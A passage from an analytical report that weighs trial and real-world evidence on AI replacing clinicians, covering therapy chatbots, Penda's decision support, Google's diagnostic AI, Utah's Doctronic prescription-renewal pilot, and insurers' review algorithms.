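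Limbic's earlier trial suggests that getting people to keep using an app may not be enough either. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, gave 540 adults either a generative AI app or digital workbooks with CBT content. People used the app 2.4 times as often and for 3.8 times as long, but after six weeks their symptoms had improved no more than those of people with workbooks. Raising use with conversational AI may therefore not fix the poor results that REEACT's researchers blamed on low use. Six weeks may be too short to show a difference, but a payer shouldn't accept time spent in an app as evidence of recovery.

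### Eye exams that patients would otherwise miss

Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. Autonomous software can read a photograph of the retina at a diabetes clinic and give a result immediately. In a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, researchers offered one group this exam and referred the other to an eye specialist. Far more of the AI group completed an exam, mainly because they didn't have to make another appointment.

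Exam completion is a process measure, but it's a sensible one here because a specialist can't find disease in a patient who never attends. Less accurate software can find more cases if it examines more patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have eye disease. Specialists detect 95% of cases among those they examine, but only 300 patients attend, so they find about 14 cases. The software detects 85%, but 900 patients get photographed, so it finds about 38.

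Those 38 people still have to see a specialist for treatment. If only half go, 19 get treated, and most of the advantage disappears. If a payer closed the specialist service to the 300 who do attend, the software would find 13 of their 15 cases, compared with 14 for the specialists. The trial supports autonomous reading where patients miss their exams. It doesn't measure how much sight the software saves, or whether it reads a retina as well as a specialist does.

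### AI advice for clinicians in Kenya

The best trial of generative AI in ordinary primary care took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, instead of a doctor. While the officer types notes, Penda's software runs in the background and warns about possible mistakes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of about 40,000 visits, found that clinicians who had the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the software and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by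 experts.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. These raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics, since some clinics supplied many more patients to one group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The software might prevent a few failures per 1,000 patients or none at all.

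Fewer errors did not produce a clear benefit. Most of these patients had infections and similar problems, and 98% of them recovered or at least didn't meet the definition of failure, so there was little room to improve. Officers with AI also wrote better notes, and reviewers who judge errors from notes may give credit for better writing as well as better care.

In the trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the most serious kind of alert and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in only 20% of cases, and the panel considered 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Someone who favours autonomous AI could fairly argue that the clinicians were less reliable than the AI.

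I don't think that inference can be ruled out, but the trial doesn't establish it.

The AI worked only from what an officer had asked, examined and typed, so its good advice depended partly on the officer's work. Without anyone to reject it, the 4% of advice that was unsafe would also have reached patients. Agweyu and colleagues set no non-inferiority margin for safety, and they warn against treating the similar results as proof that the software is equally safe. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

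The software cost about 4 cents per patient and antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents, which covers the cost of running the model but not of installing and maintaining the system. A payer could reasonably buy it on those terms to supplement the clinician.

Clinicians in the same building talk to each other, so some of the AI's advice may have reached patients in the comparison group. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment covering about 17,700 visits, addresses a similar problem. Researchers gave a chatbot to some patients of 117 doctors and made sure that another 62 doctors saw no patients who had it. They could then check whether seeing chatbot users changed how doctors treated their other patients.

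### When patients talk to the AI themselves

AI does worse when it depends on an untrained person to describe the problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave members of the public written medical cases and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The chatbots did well when researchers gave them the full case, but people using the same chatbots did no better than people using their usual methods, such as a web search. The chatbot users left out details or didn't recognise the right answer among several suggestions.

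Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI in primary care* that chatbots aren't yet ready to replace doctors. The cases were invented, so nobody was frightened or in pain, and the models are now several generations old. Newer systems ask more questions. But a payer that replaces doctors would also be replacing their skill at drawing out a patient's history, and a test that gives the software a complete case doesn't measure that skill.

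In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), Google compared an AI that interviews patients by video with primary care doctors in 120 telehealth consultations, 30 in each of four groups. Doctors were equal or better on every measure. They scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses, compared with 73% for the AI, and 90% for their management plans, compared with 82%. With only 30 consultations per group, those gaps could be partly due to chance. The largest differences were in empathy, checking that patients understood, and taking a thorough history.

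*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested another Google system, AMIE, in a clinic. AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text before their urgent care appointments while a human supervisor watched every conversation. No conversation had to be stopped under the preset safety rules, but physicians corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and every patient still had an appointment with a clinician. The results show that it would be reasonable to run a further trial.

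A much larger Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), was offered to 5,960 adults. People who used a specially designed agent felt better prepared for their appointments than people who used a basic chatbot. The study did not measure whether their health improved, and the agent prepared them to see a doctor rather than replacing the doctor.

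### Blood pressure trials without results

No published trial has compared AI for managing blood pressure with the care it would replace, which is the comparison a payer needs. HealthDay's *AI-Based Health Coaching Aids Blood Pressure Management* (2024) describes a 2024 study of automated coaching in which the systolic pressure of 141 adults fell by 5.6 mm Hg in 12 weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the drop could be mostly natural variation.

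Better trials are on the way:

- Northwestern Medicine began a trial in May 2026 that will compare automated advice with no automated advice in 1,304 patients, with results measured after a year, according to Syfrah.
- Veeva's *Digital health platform blood pressure management study* lists a trial of 10,000 people that compares an AI assistant with human case managers.
- *Artificial intelligence-assisted personalised dose titration for hypertension* (2026) is a pilot of software that helps doctors choose doses. It was designed for only 45 people.

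The 10,000-person trial is the most important to follow because it tests AI as a replacement for case managers. Assuming blood pressure varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 mm Hg, the trial could measure the difference between AI and case managers to within about 0.6 mm Hg. It would still be too small to detect a modest rise in strokes and heart attacks within a year. The assistant sends reminders, quizzes and alerts, so even a good result wouldn't show that software can safely change doses.

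### Which trials support removing the clinician

| Trial | AI compared with | Human role kept | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two radiologists | One reads every scan, two read the riskiest | 1.55 v 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 | Removing most second readings |
| Diabetes prevention | Human-led course | None in leading the course | 31.7% v 31.9% met the goal | Removing the coach |
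| Therabot | Waiting list | No therapist | Symptoms improved | Use where the alternative is no care |
| Kai | Group therapy and waiting list | Support team on call | Anxiety about 2 points better than either | Use where the alternative is no care |
| Limbic's therapy sessions | Therapists, one text session | None in the session | Higher ratings for technique | A longer trial |
| Eye exams in young people | Referral to a specialist | Specialist treats disease | More completed exams | Use where patients miss exams |
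| Penda | Same kind of clinician without AI | Clinician decides | 2.2% v 2.0% treatment failure, no clear difference | Assistance |
| Public using chatbots | People's usual methods | None | No better decisions | Neither |
| Google's video consultations | Primary care doctors | None in the consultation | Doctors equal or better | Keeping the doctor |

In both trials that support removing a person, the task was narrow and someone had already defined a good result. None of the trials supports removing the clinician who diagnoses new patients.

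### Patients who would otherwise wait

Supporters of therapy chatbots reply that comparing them with therapists is unrealistic because many people never see a therapist. In ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani makes this argument about patients on waiting lists. She is right about those patients, and a waiting-list trial measures what they stand to gain.

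A less effective treatment can produce more improvement overall if more people start it. UCLA's *Digital therapy may outperform referrals* describes a study of college students in which about 74% of those offered a digital programme started it, while 30% of those referred to a campus clinic got any treatment there. If the clinic helps each patient by 4 points and the software helps each user by 2, then 100 offers of software produce 148 points of improvement and 100 referrals produce 120. The clinic's care would have to be about two and a half times as effective as the software to match its total. But opening an app is a smaller commitment than attending a session, so some of the 74% probably got very little from it.

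As in the Medicare blood pressure example, though, a payer can add software for people who would otherwise go without care and keep the clinic for everyone else. Wider access is a reason to replace the clinic only if the payer can't afford both.

Payers also partly control the length of the waiting list. A payer that stops replacing therapists who leave will soon have longer waits, and can then truthfully say that most of its members would otherwise get no treatment. It could also take people off the list once they have been given an app, which would shorten the recorded wait. A payer that relies on waiting-list evidence should therefore have to show that it provides as many hours of therapy as before, and that people who try the app keep their place on the list.

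Trials may soon need to compare specialised products with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because many people who can't get therapy already use those instead. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026) is a small trial that makes this comparison. A company will struggle to sell a product that doesn't outperform a general chatbot, even if it clearly outperforms a waiting list.

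### Models that change faster than trials

AI models can be outdated by the time studies of them are published. *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching* (Jennings, 2025) reports that the diabetes prevention trial began in October 2021. Its results came out four years later. Penda's trial used GPT-4o, which was old by the time the paper was accepted in June 2026. Two medical AI systems that appeared in *Nature*, one of which beat doctors at diagnosis in a simulated hospital, were also running on outdated models when the papers came out, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" for this reason.

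A disappointing trial of an old model is weak evidence against a new one. For instance, the doctors' lead in Google's video consultations may not last long. A good result should apply better to newer models, since they will usually do the same job at least as well.

But better models only fix problems caused by the models themselves. At Penda, the panel approved of 92% of the serious alerts it reviewed, and more of the benefit was lost because officers didn't follow the alerts. People used Limbic's app for far longer than others used workbooks, but their symptoms didn't improve more. A more capable model might persuade more clinicians and help more patients, but benchmark scores can't show whether it would.

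Trials can also be faster. Penda enrolled its patients in 12 weeks and followed each one for 14 days, but nearly a year passed between the last enrolment and the paper's acceptance. A large payer could keep randomly assigning a small share of its members to a clinician or to the current version of the software, and look at the results every few months without waiting for a journal. That would work for blood pressure, symptoms and missed appointments, but strokes and relapses would still take years to show up.

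## What is known about AI and digital services already in use

Few payers run trials on the services they buy. Once a service is in use, most of the evidence comes from vendors' figures, outside reviews, surveys, investigations and lawsuits. These sources can show what a service costs and how many people use it, but they rarely show how the same people would have done with ordinary care.

### Diabetes programmes

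Diabetes programmes are among the oldest digital services that American employers and insurers buy. A member with type 2 diabetes typically gets a glucose meter and an app with reminders, lessons and coaching. The member keeps their doctor, so the programme replaces very little clinical work and the payer pays for both the programme and the doctor.

PHTI's *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024) covers eight companies' products. Compared with usual care, the monitoring and coaching programmes lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.23 to 0.60 percentage points. PHTI considers a difference of 0.5 points meaningful, and only three of ten comparative studies found one that large. The improvement faded over time, and PHTI found no evidence of better weight, blood pressure or cholesterol.

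PHTI estimated that the programmes would cost more than they saved if a quarter of eligible people took part. For every million people with commercial insurance, coaching programmes at $64 per user per month would add $5.1 million to first-year spending, after subtracting savings from better health. Programmes in which doctors monitor the readings, billed at doctors' standard rates, would add $21.3 million.

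PHTI made an exception for Virta, which guides people through a very low-carbohydrate diet. Some users' diabetes went into remission, but the evidence was less certain and the diet is hard to keep up. People with high blood sugar who are just starting insulin might also benefit more than average from the other programmes.

Fierce Healthcare's *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds* reported that vendors called the analysis flawed. PHTI rated whole categories and assumed that products without their own studies perform like the rest, which could be unfair to an unusually good product. The model also covers only one to three years, while diabetes can take much longer to damage the kidneys or eyes. But an improvement that fades probably won't prevent much of that damage. PHTI plans a new assessment for 2027 that will include continuous glucose monitors and newer drugs, according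 to HIT Consultant.

### Why before-and-after figures exaggerate savings

A vendor can report large gains from a programme that does nothing, because payers tend to enrol people when their results are unusually bad. Many of them would have improved anyway, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose an employer's staff with diabetes have an average HbA1c of 7.5%, and a programme enrols those whose latest readings average 9.0%. If the correlation between one reading and the next is 0.8, the group's next readings will average about 7.5 + 0.8 × (9.0 − 7.5), or 8.7%, even if the programme has no effect. The vendor can then report an improvement of 0.3 points, about as large as some of the real effects PHTI found.

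The problem is worse for medical spending, which varies more from year to year. Suppose members cost $5,000 a year on average, the programme enrols people who cost $20,000 last year, and the correlation between one year's spending and the next is 0.3. Without the programme, those people would cost about $9,500 the next year. A before-and-after report would show a saving of $10,500 per person, almost 14 times the programme's annual price of $768.

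Comparing participants with members who turned the programme down avoids some of this error but introduces another, because people who sign up may be more motivated to get well. An employer could avoid both problems by offering the programme to a random half of eligible staff in the first year, then comparing all those offered it with all those who weren't. PHTI advises payers to put financial guarantees in their contracts, but a guarantee based on before-and-after figures would still reward the vendor for regression to the mean.

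### Virtual physiotherapy

Virtual physiotherapy replaces more human work. In the products PHTI rated best, patients exercise with an app and a physiotherapist remains involved. Healthcare Innovation's *Peterson report finds value in virtual musculoskeletal solutions* reports that PHTI found these products about as good as in-person therapy for pain and function, and that it modelled a price of $995 a year.

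PHTI's *Virtual Musculoskeletal Solutions* (2024) estimates that these products save more than $700 per user per year compared with in-person therapy. The estimate comes from a model of low back pain and applies only when the product replaces in-person sessions. Assuming the $700 is what remains after paying the product's $995 price, and that people who wouldn't have seen a therapist produce no savings, the payer breaks even only if about 59% of users would otherwise have had in-person therapy. The other users may still benefit, but they add to the payer's costs.

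PHTI's *Virtual MSK Solutions Executive Summary* (2024), which covers musculoskeletal (MSK) problems, also reports meaningful improvements over usual care. But usual care generally meant doctors' visits and pain management without physical therapy, so that result doesn't support replacing therapists.

Products that add remote monitoring to in-person therapy raised total spending, according to PHTI's *Virtual MSK Solutions Overview for Policymakers* (2024). PHTI thought apps without a therapist might suit people with milder problems at the right price, but it lacked enough pricing data to estimate their effect on budgets.

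Digital tools seem rarely to have fully replaced ordinary care, even where providers keep the savings. The survey of 276 accountable care organisations described earlier found the tools in use only alongside ordinary care. One former executive of such an organisation told PHTI that clinicians resisted changing how they worked. The survey dates from 2023 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about today's AI, and it counted organisations rather than the patients who used the tools.

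### An AI physiotherapy clinic in the NHS

An NHS trust in England has used Flok Health's app in place of many physiotherapy appointments. The app treats back pain with recorded video of a human physiotherapist, which the software selects and adapts for each patient. According to Future Care Capital, Flok treats patients on the trust's behalf instead of just licensing software to it, and the app is cleared as a medical device to automate triage, assessment and treatment.

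Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust tried an AI physiotherapy service for 12 weeks in 2025. It was available to more than 2,500 patients (The Guardian, *First NHS AI-run physio clinic in England halves back-pain waiting list*, 2025), and waits for back pain reportedly fell by 55% (Digital Health, *AI physio clinic more than halves NHS back pain waiting list*). IT Brief UK reported that more than 98% of patients stayed entirely on the digital platform and 80% considered it at least as good as traditional physiotherapy.

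With shorter waits, people in pain get help sooner and physiotherapists have more time for complex cases. But a shorter waiting list doesn't show that patients have recovered. If 550 of 1,000 people waiting accept an app instead, the list falls by 55% as soon as they accept, whether or not the app helps them. The 98% figure has a similar weakness, because it would also count patients who give up on the app and live with the pain without seeing a clinician.

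The published results don't compare patients' pain and movement with those of similar patients who saw a physiotherapist. Back pain often improves by itself, so even good recovery figures wouldn't show how well the service works without that comparison. NICE thinks digital products for low back pain may reduce pain and improve function, which is encouraging but much weaker than finding that they work as well as seeing a physiotherapist. The trust could learn more by comparing the share of Flok patients who come back with back pain within a year with the share among patients who had appointments.

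### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a chatbot, Doctronic, that takes over a doctor's decision about whether to renew a prescription. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask it for a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot checks their identity, asks about symptoms and side effects, and looks up their prescriptions in a national pharmacy database. It can renew about 190 drugs, but it can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients go to the company's website themselves, so no insurer has to agree to buy the service.

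Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of doctor review for AI prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check than the draft agreement requires.

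The state has published results from the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

| AI's decision | Requests | Doctors' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first doctor agreed in 655 cases; a first or second doctor agreed in 698 |
| Send to a doctor | 280 | Appropriate in 193 cases, overcautious in 87 |

In about 22 cases, or 3% of the AI's proposed renewals, neither doctor found the renewal appropriate on the information available. The first doctor usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, so this isn't a count of patients who would have been harmed. But second doctors reviewed only the cases the first doctor had questioned, so their review could only raise the agreement rate. They might have objected to some of the 655 approved renewals if they had checked those too.

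According to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. The published percentages don't show this, because no second doctor reviewed the cases the first had approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's doctors, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

Doctronic has advertised a higher figure, claiming that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). According to the company's agreement with Utah, that figure comes from its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits and refers to how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's. The AI's top diagnosis matched in 81% of cases. Neither figure measures agreement on prescription renewals.

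Agreement with doctors is also a limited test, because the doctors judged the AI's own notes and could miss any symptom it hadn't asked about.

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Even if 250 patients had no serious incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Doctors were also checking every prescription renewal, and the state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

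### The dispute over Utah's safeguards

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the prescription-renewal pilot only after it had started. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it, arguing that a doctor who renews a prescription should check for side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening illness. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that the pilot is a controlled test and that doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

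The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals are often careless too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that busy clinics approve many requests with little review, and that a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency 30-day refill without asking the prescriber. The office therefore recommended encouraging patients to share their medical records with Doctronic but not requiring it. It concedes that missing records matter most for patients with long-term illnesses, as Doctronic's patients have.

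They justify this lighter rule partly by saying that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But the same memorandum proposes requiring recent tests for three listed drugs that prevent blood clots and for the diuretic chlorthalidone. Officials also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and the state has since removed one drug from the list. These changes came months after patients started using the service, which suggests that consulting the medical board earlier would have helped.

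Officials also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The company has malpractice insurance for the AI, and the pilot agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the terms might discourage patients who read them from suing. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. She also warns that companies may later make large changes to a tool without the initial level of scrutiny, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

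When ABC News reported on the pilot in July, the board overseeing it had five AI specialists and no doctors. The state now has a wider advisory group that includes clinicians and Mello. It has also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

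### Illinois bans AI therapy

Illinois took the opposite approach with a 2025 law that bars companies from offering AI as therapy and bars therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Therapists may still use AI for work such as scheduling and notes. A payer in Illinois therefore can't legally replace a therapist with a chatbot, however good the chatbot's trial results are. Utah, by contrast, has waived licensing rules for a youth therapy programme being tested in some schools, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

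The Illinois law protects patients who have a therapist from having that therapist replaced by untested software. It does less for people without a therapist, because it doesn't create appointments and they can still confide in a general chatbot. Pearson (2026), in *Patients Use AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, notes that over a million people a week show signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations with ChatGPT. She argues that regulators should set standards for specialised products instead of leaving people with general ones. Because of the ban, Illinois also won't produce evidence about whether supervised AI therapy works.

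### Algorithms that review care

Insurers also use algorithms to help decide whether to pay for care that clinicians recommend. The software takes over part of the work of the insurers' reviewers and does not treat patients, but a refusal to pay can end a patient's treatment.

The best-known example is nH Predict, which uses data on similar past patients to estimate how long a patient will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. A company owned by UnitedHealth developed it, and private Medicare Advantage plans have used it. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families accuse UnitedHealth of relying on these predictions to cut off nursing home care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions, which its medical staff base on Medicare's rules. In 2025 a judge dismissed some claims but allowed the families to pursue others,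 including breach of contract. The judge did not decide whether the accusations were true.

The families' lawyers put the tool's error rate at about 90%, because insurers reversed about that share of appealed denials. But very few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases. If an insurer made 1,000 denials, and patients appealed ten and won nine, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%. Having independent doctors review a random sample of denials would give a much better estimate.

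*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report on three large Medicare Advantage insurers by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's rate of denying care after a hospital stay roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022, while the company was automating parts of its reviews. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but the requests may also have changed, and denial rates don't measure how patients did afterwards. Insurers argue that review prevents unnecessary care. Some reviews may do so, since Medicare's hospital stays became 24% shorter in the 1980s without a detectable rise in deaths. But a plan that is paid a fixed amount per member saves money by denying care, whether or not the patient needed it.

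In January 2026, Medicare began testing AI-assisted review in six states under a model called WISeR. Technology companies check requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes and some knee surgery, and CMS pays them a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 10%, a company would earn $1,000 for stopping a $10,000 operation, whether or not the patient needed it.

CMS defends the model by pointing out that it covers services prone to waste or fraud, that a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, and that companies' pay also depends on the quality of their reviews. These protections are useful against obvious mistakes, but they work less well when a patient or doctor gives up after a refusal, because the refusal then saves money without leading to an appeal that anyone can examine.

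### Who would notice a slow decline

| Service | Who pays | Human work replaced | What is measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes programmes | Employers and insurers | Very little | Blood sugar, medical spending | Evidence of lasting benefit |
| Virtual physical therapy | Employers and insurers | In-person sessions | Pain and function | How many users would have seen a therapist |
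| Flok | NHS trust | Physiotherapy appointments | Waits, patients' ratings | Recovery compared with physiotherapy |
| Doctronic | No insurer; patients come directly | Doctors' renewal decisions | Agreement with doctors, reported incidents | Patients' health |
| nH Predict | Medicare Advantage insurers | Part of the review of claims | Denials and appeals | Health after a denial |
| WISeR | Medicare | Part of the review of requests | Averted spending, quality of reviews | Health after a refusal |

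Complaints, incident reports and appeals can reveal dramatic errors, but like lawsuits, they rarely reveal a small average decline.

Utah's planned sampling has the same difficulty. Suppose Doctronic issues 1,000 renewals a month, doctors check 5% of them, and the share of inappropriate renewals rises from 3% to 6%. The doctors would expect to find three inappropriate renewals a month instead of one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over a year they would expect 36 instead of 18, and the change would be clear. But if the share rose only to 4%, they would expect 24 instead of 18, and even a year of reviews probably couldn't distinguish the increase from chance.

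The patient's own doctor may not notice either, because Doctronic doesn't alert that doctor to a renewal and leaves it to the patient to tell them, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The renewal does appear in the pharmacy database, where a doctor can look it up. Pearson argues that mental health lacks quality measures even for existing care, so a payer that replaced its therapists might have no record of how well their patients did before.

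Payers are in the best position to detect a slow decline, because their records include later hospital stays and emergency visits for thousands of patients. Medicare can follow patients the longest, since private insurers lose track of members who leave.
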